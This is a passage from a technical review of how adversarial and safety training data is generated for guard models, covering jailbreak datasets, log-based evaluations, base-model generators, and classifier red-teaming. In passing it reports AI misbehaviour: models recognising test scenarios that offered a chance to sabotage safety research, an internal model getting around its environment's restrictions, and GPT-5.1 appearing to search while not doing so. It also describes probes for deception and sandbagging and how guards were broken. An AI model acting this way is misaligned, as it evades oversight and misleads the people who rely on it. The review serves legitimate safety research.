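These experiments show that WildJailbreak works as training data, but not how much the real tactics contributed. The team also trained models on only some of the four types, but did not replace the mined tactics with ones invented by GPT-4. Adding the adversarial examples to the direct ones reduced the success rate of human-written jailbreaks from 43.7% to 14.0%, but invented tactics might have achieved some of that reduction.

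As of 2026, the dataset's age is also a weakness. Its tactics come from conversations with chatbots of 2023 and 2024, and the selection step kept only prompts that worked on a weakly protected model of that period. The examples improved Llama 2 7B, but they might not improve a current model, which may already resist most of these tactics.

### Evaluations built from usage logs

Organizations with their own usage logs can keep more of the original situation. The UK AI Security Institute used logs of its staff's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in the same project as the refusal experiment described earlier. Souly and colleagues had a model summarize each logged session as a task. A second model then acted out the task with a simulated user and simulated tools, in an environment that closely resembled the real product.

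They showed Claude models a simulated session next to a real one and asked which was the test. On ordinary tasks, most of the models did worse than guessing. The best model, the preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. On the institute's own scenarios, which gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research, the models could tell the difference, and they often mentioned in their reasoning how sensitive and consequential the situation was.

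Souly and colleagues distinguish two kinds of clue that a scenario is artificial. Some come from the environment, such as an implausible tool or a user who writes unnaturally, and real logs help to remove them. Others come from the task itself. The institute had no logs of real opportunities for sabotage, so it had to invent those scenarios, and their subject matter revealed that they were artificial.

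Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), from Anthropic and its fellowship program, found the same limit in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. They gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to build its tests from, then measured how often a model judge mistook a test for the real session beside it. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart. The real materials raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8% for coding tasks that tempted the tested model to cheat, but left it near zero for a scenario in which the model learned that it would be shut down. Rewriting that scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

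Their most useful result for judging adversarial data came from comparing real conversations with each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to mistake a real conversation for a test if it was a harmful one from WildChat than if it was a coding session. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. The comparison used only ten harmful conversations, but it suggests that an example can look like a test to a model simply because it is harmful, and that a model's suspicion is therefore a poor measure of realism for harmful examples, which matter most here.

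OpenAI has removed the rewriting step. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next answer. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. A detector classified about 5% of the real conversations and a similar share of the simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the samples in every conventional test they tried.

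They also compared this random sample with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, an evaluation made up of real messages that caused earlier models to misbehave. The comparison covered kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The random sample correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common in 92% of cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 54%. These percentages fit a total of only 13 cases, so the exact gap is uncertain. The random sample also did no better overall than assuming that each problem would stay as common as before. Still, it makes sense that messages chosen because an older model failed on them would be a poor guide to how often a new model will fail. They remain useful for stress tests and training, where frequency matters less.

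Incident records are the most selective seeds. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that got around restrictions on its environment during long tasks, which existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access and turned the failures into new adversarial evaluations. It reports that improvement on these evaluations led to safer behavior in use, but gives no figures. It also replayed a small set of the original situations with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. Because the company designed those safeguards in response to the same incidents, the replay could not show how well they handle other kinds of failure.

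### Missing people and missing harms

Real data only contains what people have already tried, so a log can't include a kind of jailbreak invented after it was recorded. This limits inputs more than outputs, because an old message can still expose a new fault in a model. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used recent OpenAI models to answer about 100,000 WildChat conversations. GPT-5.1 had developed a fault where it used its web search as a calculator while appearing to search. The old conversations triggered this about as often as real use did, even though people wrote them before anyone had seen the fault.

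WildChat's users were also unusual. They received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 if they agreed to publication of their conversations, and Sheahan and Carroll point out that such people may avoid sensitive subjects. About two thirds of the conversations in their sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Estimates of how often models misbehave were still within roughly a factor of three of the real rates on average, but the errors were about 37 times larger for problems linked to long tasks with tools, which WildChat hardly contains.

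Developers' own logs have gaps too. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. Someone planning serious misuse may well prefer one of these routes, in which case the sample would contain too few of the most relevant conversations.

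Severe harms are rare even in complete logs. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including it. Collecting more data also makes the selection step harder, because a classifier that wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless conversations would produce a thousand false alarms from that sample.

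The classifier can also miss cases, and a team that looks only at flagged conversations will never notice. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) addressed this in a study of 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Clinicians also reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations, whether or not software had flagged them. If such a review finds no missed case, the true rate is probably below 3/600, or 0.5%. That would still allow for up to about 100 missed cases in 20,000 conversations.

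Provider filters can remove severe cases later. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026), which compares real user messages with simulated ones, dropped a case from all five versions of its data whenever a provider's policy blocked one of them. This keeps the comparison fair, and the study still had at least 4,903 cases for each model. In an adversarial dataset, the same rule would discard the seeds the team most wanted.

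### Privacy, consent and public seeds

A conversation can still identify someone after names, addresses and account details are removed. A rare illness, a small town and an unusual job can be enough in combination, and a rewrite that keeps the meaning of a message may keep all three. A team has to remove or change such facts before it rewrites the seed, especially if the generator belongs to another company, because sending the text there itself discloses it. *Beyond the Final Prompt* sent conversations to a model provider only after explicit authorization for the study.

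Redaction can also damage the data. In a request to harass a particular person, the personal details may be part of the harm, and replacing them with a bracketed label makes the example start to resemble diluted output. If only the harmful examples come from real conversations, a classifier can also learn to associate brackets with harm. Substituting invented details of the same kind avoids both problems, as long as they don't match a real person.

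The strength of consent varies with the source. WildChat's users agreed to the release of their conversations, and Ash's users agreed to share theirs for research, but the people those users wrote about gave no such consent. People who post on a public forum have not necessarily agreed to have their posts used to train a classifier of harmful speech.

Protecting privacy makes the data harder for others to check. Williams and colleagues publish only total rates and statistical comparisons, and *Beyond the Final Prompt* releases coded case labels and numerical measures but no text. Outside researchers can examine the calculations but can't read the examples to see whether the labels are right.

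Anyone can inspect public seeds, but the same conversations can end up in both training and test data. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, takes its safe prompts from WildChat, which also supplied many of WildJailbreak's tactics. Sheahan and Carroll cite three other benchmarks built from WildChat. A model may have seen these conversations in training, so a good score could partly reflect memorization. *TRACE* also takes all its unsafe prompts from a different dataset, S-Eval, so a classifier trained on the benchmark could predict the label by recognizing the source, a shortcut Fomin found elsewhere.

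Rewriting makes the overlap harder to detect, because a search for identical text won't find two versions of one seed. A team can prevent overlap within its own data by splitting the seeds into training and test sets before generating variations. It can't control how other developers have used the same public conversations, so at least part of the test set has to come from unpublished material.

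## Using base models and older models

A team without suitable real data can use a generator that never learned to refuse, or learned to refuse less thoroughly than current chat models. This avoids much of the trouble that safety training causes, but these generators can be hard to direct, and their text may not resemble what the target model would write.

A base model estimates which words are likely to come next rather than treating its input as a request, and its training text included insults, scams and threats. If a page lists three abusive comments followed by the number 4, a fourth abusive comment is a likely continuation. An instruction-tuned model treats the same page as a user's request for abuse, and its safety training makes it more likely to refuse.

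A base model is also hard to control because it does not reliably follow instructions. A researcher who wants subtler comments has to choose different examples instead of asking for them. The model may continue past the comment into a moderator's reply or an advertisement, so the team's software has to work out where the comment ends. Labeling the outputs is a bigger problem. An instruction would serve as a weak first label, but a base model only continues the examples in its prompt, and its text can drift away from them. The team therefore has to check every output to label it.

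### Four kinds of generator

People often lump base models together with three other kinds of generator that may refuse less than current chat models.

| Generator | Follows instructions | Refuses harmful requests | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Poorly | Sometimes, if it is recent | Anyone, if the developer publishes it |
| Older instruction-tuned model | Yes | Often | Customers, until the company retires it |
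| Open-weight model with light safety training | Yes | Depends on the topic | Anyone |
| Helpful-only model | Yes | Rarely | Mostly the developer's own staff |

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the network learned in training, so anyone can run the model and keep a copy. Developers differ widely in how much safety training they give these models before release. Other people also circulate altered versions that no longer refuse requests, and a team that uses one has to justify the alteration as well as the data.

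Age alone is a poor guide to refusals. In Chu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 produced harmful responses more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

The language models available in 2022 rarely refused, so early projects hardly faced this choice. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez et al., DeepMind, 2022) used one model to write test questions for a chatbot and a classifier to find the offensive replies, which numbered in the tens of thousands. Hartvigsen and colleagues released *ToxiGen* (2022), a set of 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups. They gave GPT-3 lists of similar statements to continue, and for part of the set they used a toxicity classifier to influence GPT-3's choice of words. They wanted toxic statements that didn't rely on slurs, and such statements are still one of the hardest things to get from a chat model.

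### Base drafts, refined by a second model

*BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) tries to combine a base model's variety with an instruction-tuned model's control. Given three examples, the base model drafts a new one. An instruction-tuned model then rewrites each draft separately, with instructions to keep the concept and improve qualities such as realism and correctness. In the main tests, both models were versions of Llama 3.1 70B, and the tasks included school math problems, emails, newsgroup posts and coding questions.

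The measure of variety was the average similarity in meaning between every pair of generated texts, so a lower figure means more variety. For math problems, the average was 0.313 for the base model and 0.421 for the instruction-tuned one. For emails, it was 0.350 and 0.450. When the models could choose among 20 newsgroups, the base model covered 19 in 500 posts, and the instruction-tuned model covered at most 14. A similar gap in a guard model's training data would be serious because the data might miss whole categories of harm.

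The exception was coding questions, where the base model's average similarity was higher (0.468 against 0.389) because it kept repeating phrases from the examples in its prompt.

Asking an instruction-tuned model for variety helped only somewhat. When GPT-4o wrote math problems as a series of different characters, its output was as varied as the base model's, with an average similarity of 0.308. But Zhu and colleagues found that much of this variety was in the stories around the problems, and the math itself varied less. The equivalent in adversarial data would be the same threat repeated by different characters.

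Another test measured realism by showing GPT-4o one generated text alongside three real ones and asking it to pick the one of lowest quality. Random guessing would miss the generated text 75% of the time. The instruction-tuned model's texts generally escaped detection more often than the base model's. Refining the base model's drafts made them harder to detect in every domain and barely changed their variety.

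Some of the scores were well above 75%, so GPT-4o did worse than guessing. Zhu and colleagues explain that if a model always writes the most common kind of text, its output can look more normal than real data, which includes oddities. This is a reason to distrust the measure for adversarial data, since a set of standard, predictable insults could score better than real abuse.

In the downstream evaluation, a small Llama model was trained on 1,000 generated math problems and tested on 500 real ones from GSM8K, a public benchmark. The model scored 21.8% before this training.

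| Drafts from | Refined by | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned Llama | No one | 17.8% |
| Base Llama | No one | 22.4% |
| Instruction-tuned Llama | Instruction-tuned Llama | 25.4% |
| Base Llama | Instruction-tuned Llama | 29.8% |
| Instruction-tuned Llama | GPT-4o | 30.8% |
| Base Llama | GPT-4o | 35.8% |

The paper also gives 32.8% for the all-Llama version of the method, without explaining the difference. Its headline figure, a 101% improvement, compares 35.8% with 17.8%, so it includes the benefit of a stronger refiner. With the refiner held constant, base drafts beat instruction-tuned drafts by only 4.4 points in one comparison and 5.0 in the other. Refining instruction-tuned drafts with Llama added 7.6 points, so refining contributed more than the choice of drafting model. A gap of around five points on a 500-question test could be due to chance, although the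 agreement between the two comparisons makes that less likely.

The results also depended on which model did the refining. On coding questions and on one of two question-answering tasks, data from the all-Llama 70B version did no better than data from the instruction-tuned model alone. Results improved when GPT-4o was the refiner.

None of these tasks was adversarial. The closest was writing spam to train a spam filter, which few models would refuse to do. The extra variety will probably carry over to harmful text, because it seems to come from how base models learn and appeared in most of the tasks. The refining step is much less certain to carry over, because an instruction-tuned model has no reason to refuse a math problem but may refuse to improve an abusive message, or may tone it down. When Chu and colleagues asked models to polish harmful texts, only about a third came back harmful.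 If the refiner softens the worst drafts most, the finished set will lean towards mild cases even though the base model wrote severe ones.

The other unknown is yield. In *Think Less, Label Better*, Shi, Macdonald and colleagues (2025) built a similar system at the telecom company Ericsson to write troubleshooting questions and answers, and counted how many passed automatic checks.

| Generator | Passed the checks | Yield | Average similarity of questions |
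|---|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 13 of 386 | 3.4% | 0.35 |
| Base model, then instruction-tuned model | 273 of 813 | 33.6% | 0.47 |
| Instruction-tuned model only | 303 of 394 | 76.9% | 0.65 |

At these rates, 1,000 usable examples would require about 29,700 attempts from the base model, 3,000 from the combination and 1,300 from the instruction-tuned model. The checks were demanding because the technical terms in each answer had to appear in the supplied documents. An insult is much easier to get right. The same small model also did the refining and the scoring, so the scores may have favored its own writing. Still, one would expect the same order for most tasks. A yield of 3.4% may be tolerable when software checks the examples, but it is too low when people have to read 29,700 hateful messages.

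### Toxic and unsafe text from open models

*ToxiLab* (2024) compared six families of open models on generating toxic data. It recorded how many outputs were valid examples of hate speech or of attacks on political figures. The published figures are only upper or lower limits.

At least 85% of the examples Mistral 7B produced were valid, for both hate speech and political attacks. For Vicuna 13B, a LLaMA model that outside researchers had trained to chat, the figures were at least 85% for hate speech and 70% for political attacks. LLaMA 2 13B reached 85% for political attacks but no more than 10% for hate speech. Gemma 7B refused to write any hate speech, though at least half of its political attacks were valid. So a model can have light safety training on one subject and strict training on another, and a team that chooses a generator after testing it on a single category may see it fail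 on another.

A low yield also doesn't show why a model failed. At most 10% of BLOOM's output was valid hate speech, and *ToxiLab* attributes the model's failures to safety training. But BLOOM's developers first released it as a base model, so it may have been bad at following the instructions.

Even the best open models wrote repetitive and overly blunt text when only prompted. The researchers therefore trained Mistral further on a mixture of human-labeled text about hate, violence and sex, then used its new output to train classifiers. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of harmful texts a classifier catches with the share of texts it flags that are harmful. It rose from 0.608 to 0.672 for hate speech and from 0.534 to 0.835 for sexual content, which put Mistral ahead of GPT-4 on both. For self-harm, which the mixture left out, F1 fell from 0.560 to 0.541. Training Mistral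 on hate speech alone did not help either, with a best score of 0.590.

The further training used 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless examples, and a team that already has 6,000 labeled examples needs a generator less. The main results don't include a classifier trained only on those examples, so they can't show how much the generated text helped.

The second case uses a base model. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that a model can pass standard safety tests and then answer harmful requests after a single small update on harmless data. They needed unsafe answers to train such a model, but the instruction-tuned model tended to avoid writing them, so they switched to its base version. The base model did not reliably write coherent or unsafe answers until they added a few handwritten examples to its prompt. They then ran the output through Llama Guard, Meta's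 guard model, and kept 1,000 prompts with answers it labeled unsafe.

Their description gives no yield, so it is unclear how much text they discarded. The data suited their purpose, which only required plainly unsafe answers. It would be less suitable for training a new guard model, because the filter keeps only text that Llama Guard already flags, including false alarms.

Bakman and colleagues did not need a base model for everything. For an experiment on honesty, they told the model to give wrong answers to trivia questions and kept the answers that shared nothing with the correct one. Safety training rarely stops a model from giving a false answer about a capital city, because such an answer is harmless enough. A team should check whether its intended generator refuses before accepting the disadvantages of a base model.

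### When the generator is not the target

Text from a base model or an older model is usually off-policy data. This matters little for a guard model that screens users' requests, because people write the real ones. It matters more for a classifier that judges the target's answers, and most for an activation probe, which reads the target's internal state. When a probe's training data contains another model's lies, the target is only processing them, and its internal state may be different when it produces a lie itself.

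Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a safety research organization, tested this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. In the training procedure they study, a lie detector flags suspicious answers so that an expensive, careful reviewer only has to look at those. The detector is a probe, which needs labeled examples of truthful and deceptive answers.

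Their usual dataset, DolusChat, contains 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers, written in advance by people or by leading commercial models. For comparison, they had the target model write its own pairs, which a second model checked. This produced a usable pair for about 90% of the prompts, so these Llama models resisted very little. They then tried each kind of data both for training the detector and for testing it.

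| Detector trained on answers by | Detector judged answers by | False alarms, 8B target | False alarms, 70B target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others | Others | Lowest | Lowest |
| Others | The target | Highest | Highest |
| The target | Others | In between | Nearly the highest |
| The target | The target | In between | Low |

Training a detector on an old model's lies and then using it on a new model is the worst combination. For the 8B target, a detector sensitive enough to catch nearly all the lies also flagged more than half of the truthful answers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are deceptive, and the detector catches 99 of them but also flags half of the truthful answers. The reviewer would receive 5,049 answers, of which 4,950 are truthful.

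Surprisingly, the detector raised the fewest false alarms when it was both trained and tested on off-policy data, meaning text written by people or other models. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that those answers were shorter and cleaner, which made them easier to classify. A team that tested its detector only on more of the same off-policy data would therefore see excellent results and have no warning that it might do worse on the model's own text.

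The mismatch did less harm to the resulting models. At 70B, the rate of undetected deception was about the same in all four conditions. The target's own answers weren't entirely natural either, because the researchers had prompted it to deceive. A model that lies on instruction may differ internally from one that lies without being told to.

*The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025) examines that difference by comparing probes trained on four kinds of data: the target's natural behavior, its behavior when it has an incentive to misbehave, its behavior when told to misbehave, and off-policy text. Probes for behavior that is evident in the text itself were robust. Probes for deception, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) were much more likely to fail when the subject or setting changed. The paper recommends testing probes on cases where the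 target had an incentive to misbehave, to predict such failures before deployment.

Base models and older models are a reasonable source of toxic text, because the harm is in the words regardless of who wrote them. They are a poor source of deceptive answers for a probe, because the target model didn't generate those answers. The base version of the target, which Bakman and colleagues used, is probably closer to the target than an unrelated model would be, but its text is still off-policy.

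### Retired models and restricted access

A company can also withdraw the model used to generate a dataset. OpenAI removed the original GPT-3 models, the family used to generate *ToxiGen*, on January 4, 2024. It automatically redirected requests for the base models, made under their usual names, to newer replacements. A researcher who reran an old script after that date could have collected text from a different model without noticing.

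The replacement base models, davinci-002 and babbage-002, have also been retired. The *Deprecations* page in OpenAI's developer documentation lists their shutdown date as September 28, 2026, and Microsoft gives January 27, 2025 for its Azure service. OpenAI also scheduled several versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model families that wrote much of WildJailbreak, to shut down on October 23, 2026.

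OpenAI is also due to shut down GPT-4o, the strongest refiner in *BARE*, on January 14, 2027. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but its own list shows it announced this shutdown only three months ahead. From January 6, 2027, it will also stop letting existing customers start new fine-tuning jobs, which train its models further on the customers' own data. Work like *ToxiLab*'s second stage will then need an open-weight model.

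Once a provider retires a model, other researchers can't check the reported yield or add a missing category under the same conditions, though the existing dataset remains just as useful. An open-weight generator avoids this problem if the team records the exact version and settings. This is a strong practical reason to use one, even when a commercial model writes slightly better text.

Helpful-only models would remove the need for most of these compromises. A developer can use the helpful-only version of the model it wants to monitor, which should reduce the off-policy problem. But developers seem to have published little about who outside the company may use such models. The nearest public arrangement is for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 describes two levels of access for approved defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for explicitly authorized work. Neither would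 probably help a team that needs hate speech or fraudulent messages. So outside researchers have to use the weaker generators and cannot reproduce the adversarial data that developers can produce.

### Refusals in newer base models

Base models increasingly learn to refuse, which weakens the case for using them. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that a group of base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models. Both kinds refused only 3% of harmless requests. A likely cause is that web text now contains many chatbot answers, including refusals, and some developers deliberately add instructions and model-written text to the training data for base models.

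The 48% figure applies to direct requests. A base model that continues a page of examples may refuse less often, since a refusal would be unlikely to follow a list of abusive comments. A team can check by generating a few hundred texts and reading them for both open refusals and softened examples.

Developers may soon deliberately teach refusal during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a dataset called RefuseWeb, made from the web pages with the worst safety scores. A model rewrote each page as a conversation in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant declines and explains why. A base model trained on enough of these conversations would learn to refuse before any instruction tuning.

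Training text can also affect how a base model portrays an AI system. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI, to test whether text about misbehaving AI makes a model more likely to misbehave when it plays an assistant. If it does, a base model that writes a deceptive assistant's answers may be imitating fiction and online commentary about deceptive AI, and its answers could look very different from the target's own deception.

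One way around learned refusals is to use a base model whose training data predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, such as the first LLaMA. But that data lacks the slang, scams and jailbreaks that people have invented since, which a guard model also needs to recognize.

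## Pipelines with several stages

A team can also divide the writing into stages and give each one to a different model, program or person. BARE had two stages, drafting and refining, but a full pipeline for safety data can have eight. Dividing the work gives the team more control over what the dataset covers. It also makes bad examples easier to trace, because the team can inspect each stage's output.

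### The usual sequence

Pipelines differ in order and detail, but most include some version of these stages.

| Stage | Input | Output | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | The harm the team wants to catch | Categories of harmful and harmless content | Unclear boundaries, or no harmless categories |
| List of topics | The policy | Specific topics within each category | Generic topics, with rare ones missing |
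| Attributes | The topics | Combinations of topic, language, style and type of user | The same few combinations, or implausible ones |
| Draft | One combination | A request or an answer | Refusal or diluted output |
| Transformation | A draft | Translations, paraphrases and disguised versions | The meaning changes but the label does not |
| Filter | Drafts and their transformed versions | The examples that look valid | Invalid examples pass and unusual valid ones do not |
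| Label | The accepted examples | Examples marked harmful or harmless | The label matches the instruction and not the text |
| Removal of duplicates | The labeled examples | The finished dataset | Reworded copies survive |

Mistakes made in an early stage carry through to later ones. No later stage can restore a topic that the list left out, and a diluted draft that goes through ten transformations becomes eleven bad examples. Filtering therefore makes sense both before and after the transformations.

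Labels can be uncertain even when people assign them. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) had three people independently label each prompt and answer for *Granite Guardian*, a family of guard models from IBM. Their agreement scores were 0.86 for violence but only 0.73 for jailbreak prompts and 0.67 for answers to them. A pipeline that relies on a single label per example hides this disagreement.

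The last stage can select prompts for what they add to the dataset, as well as remove duplicates. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features people can often interpret. They identified features that were more common in safety data than in general data, then picked the prompts that added the most new ones per word. A model trained on 1,200 of these prompts gave fewer unsafe answers on all six test sets than one trained on 1,200 random prompts from the same pool. On one set of jailbreaks, the unsafe rate was 10.0%, compared with 19.7% for the model trained on random prompts. Grouping prompts by overall meaning and sampling from the groups was barely better than random selection. When the score wasn't divided by prompt length, the method favored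 long prompts, and the resulting model did worse than the model trained on random prompts on two sets of plain harmful requests.

### From a written policy to training data

The best-documented pipeline of this kind comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which trained two guard models, one to check what users send and one to check what the model answers. The policy, called a constitution, lists harmful and harmless categories in plain language.

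In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful list covers acquiring, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless list has three groups: ordinary chemistry, such as cooking and cleaning products; harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as counterfeiting; and harmless subjects outside chemistry. Counterfeiting is on the harmless list only because this classifier is meant to detect chemical weapons content, and other safeguards are meant to cover other crimes.

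A helpful-only model wrote requests for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed refusals. The team then expanded the data by translating and paraphrasing it, changing the system prompt, applying known jailbreak techniques, and combining these changes. They added ordinary requests collected from contractors. For some versions, they also had a helpful-only model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones.

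Sharma and colleagues list several lessons about data quality, not all of which they tested in controlled experiments. Even helpful-only models sometimes refused or went off topic, and training on that text could weaken the classifier. Poor attack examples could also do more harm than good, so the researchers recommend confirming that each attack gets a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. They left the invented attacks out of the chemical-weapons version because the supposedly harmless examples that came with them were too close to the harmful categories.

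They also checked their test prompts for changes in meaning. A helpful-only model answered both the original request and the transformed one, and the team discarded the transformed prompt if the answers had too little in common. The same check would work for training data, but it depends on the model's ability to answer, so it may also discard a prompt that kept its meaning but confused the model.

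### Why harmless categories matter

The harmless list had a large effect on how many attacks the classifiers caught. Sharma and colleagues improved robustness by over 40% when they added data generated from the list to training data that already included ordinary requests from contractors.

The likely reason is how a team sets a classifier's threshold, the score above which it blocks a message. The team chooses a threshold that keeps false alarms below a limit. If the classifier gives high scores to harmless questions about bleach or batteries, the team has to raise the threshold, and more real attacks fall below it. Better harmless examples bring those scores down, so the team can lower the threshold. Ordinary requests help less because few of them score near the threshold.

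Leaving out any one of the three harmless groups also reduced performance, especially for the classifier that checks answers. More training data and more kinds of transformation both improved detection. In early experiments, the team could reduce false alarms by finding subjects that one version blocked too often, adding them to the harmless list and training again. An advantage of starting from a written policy is that the team can fix a weakness by editing a list and rerunning the pipeline.

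### The red-team result

To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a subject. They offered up to $15,000 per report. They estimate that about 183 people actively took part, spending 3,242 to 7,417 hours in total. None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

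That is a strong result, but the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A guard that blocks almost half of ordinary conversations will stop many attacks whether or not its training data is good.

The team then built a more practical version for chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and fewer than 5% of automatically generated jailbreaks succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers. These attacks used techniques that the team had kept out of the training data, which makes the test more convincing. But no one adapted the attacks to the new classifiers, as the human testers had done with the prototype. So the system with the low refusal rate is not the one that withstood thousands of hours of attacks.

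The practical version also had trouble with advanced material. It blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. The team found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the mistakes came partly from the classifier's limited knowledge. The data may also have contributed, because the chemistry group in the harmless list covered mostly everyday and school material.

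### What changed in the 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) kept the method of generating data and changed the classifiers. The older design checked requests and answers separately, so it could miss harm apparent only when the two were read together. The new exchange classifier reads the answer alongside the request. The team found that their existing classifier for requests already did this well without special training, so fixing the weakness did not require better training data.

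They also reduced the compute needed by having a small classifier check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, the first check is an activation probe, which takes almost no compute and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
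| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The final version has the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities found per query, but that rate is based on only one discovery. At the older design's rate, testers would have expected about 3.7 discoveries in 198,000 queries and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The improvement in robustness is therefore much less certain than the reduction in cost.

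Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Their rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the drop did not come from the new architecture. No one in the paid testing program found a universal jailbreak for the final version or for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the program broke the two-classifier version with considerable effort and automated tools.

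The probe needed only about a quarter of the training examples, and adding more did not improve it. It also performed about as well with the pipeline's simple harmful-or-harmless labels as with graded scores from a large trained classifier. The simple labels, which were taken from the policy categories, were therefore good enough, at least for this task.

### Expanding topics and grounding them in evidence

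A policy with ten categories still leaves the generator to choose topics within each, and it tends to return to the same few ideas. *SAGE-RT* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier pipeline whose requests often began with the same phrase. To avoid this repetition, the researchers expanded the topics first. They started with 6 broad categories and 32 subcategories, which a model divided into about 300 narrow topics (the paper gives both 279 and 320). A second model wrote articles, blog posts and similar texts about each topic. The pipeline then extracted requests from those texts in nine forms, such as direct questions, role-play and coding tasks. Writing the texts first helps because they mention details missing from the topic list. The pipeline produced about 51,000 prompts.

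The paper's 100% success rate against GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 is weak evidence of the prompts' quality, because Kumar and colleagues counted a whole category as a success if one prompt in it worked. If the 51,000 prompts were spread evenly, each of the 32 subcategories would have nearly 1,600. A model that failed on one prompt in 300 would have about a 99.5% chance of failing at least once in any given subcategory.

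Expanding a list this way can only draw on what the model already associates with a topic. In *NodeSyn*, a Google project, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) brought in outside knowledge at two points. They trained a model on 2,576 examples from experts to divide subjects into three levels of topics. Human reviewers judged 88% of its topics accurate, up from 60% before training. A second model then searched for published sources on each topic and extracted details such as the country and social group affected. The pipeline combined these details with the topics to write its queries.

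The team tested four unnamed commercial models on medical advice and self-harm. A medical answer failed if it gave no warning or disclosure, and a self-harm answer failed if it was harmful or risky. The table shows the average failure rate across the four models.

| Source of the queries | Medical advice | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompting | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Written by people | 23.6% | 7.9% |
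| NodeSyn, two levels of topics | 24.9% | 13.8% |
| NodeSyn, three levels of topics | 29.8% | 16.5% |

The NodeSyn abstract claims failure rates up to five times higher than with human-written queries, a figure that comes from one model on one subject. On average, the full version of NodeSyn produced about twice as many failures as human-written queries on self-harm and about a quarter more on medical advice. It did far better than simple prompting on both.

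It is less clear how much the third level of topics helped. Rashid and colleagues report that both increases were statistically significant, but they pooled four models' answers to the same queries and tested them as independent, which overstates the certainty. The automatic rater was also wrong in 60 of the 700 cases that people checked. The retrieved evidence might be the most valuable part of the method, but the comparison can't test this because both versions of NodeSyn used it.

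### The generator, guard and judge loop

Data for reducing over-refusal must include prompts that a cautious model rejects but a careful reader would accept. Few first drafts meet both conditions, so these pipelines revise them in a loop.

In the version by Li and colleagues, the generator rewrites an existing harmless prompt so that it looks riskier, and a guard model labels the result. If the guard labels it harmless, the generator makes the prompt look more harmful. If the guard labels it harmful, a third model judges whether it actually is. A harmful prompt goes back for revision with the judge's comments, and a harmless one enters the dataset. Another step produces an answer that helps with the harmless part of the prompt and avoids any risky part.

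In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had used a similar loop to make about 16,000 prompts in 44 categories. To vary the content, they first extracted people, places, objects and ideas from existing toxic prompts. They tested each new prompt on a pool of language models instead of one guard, and kept it only if at least one model refused. Another model made the final decision on whether the prompt was harmless. They then removed near-duplicates, balanced the categories and had people check the prompts in the 1,100-example test set.

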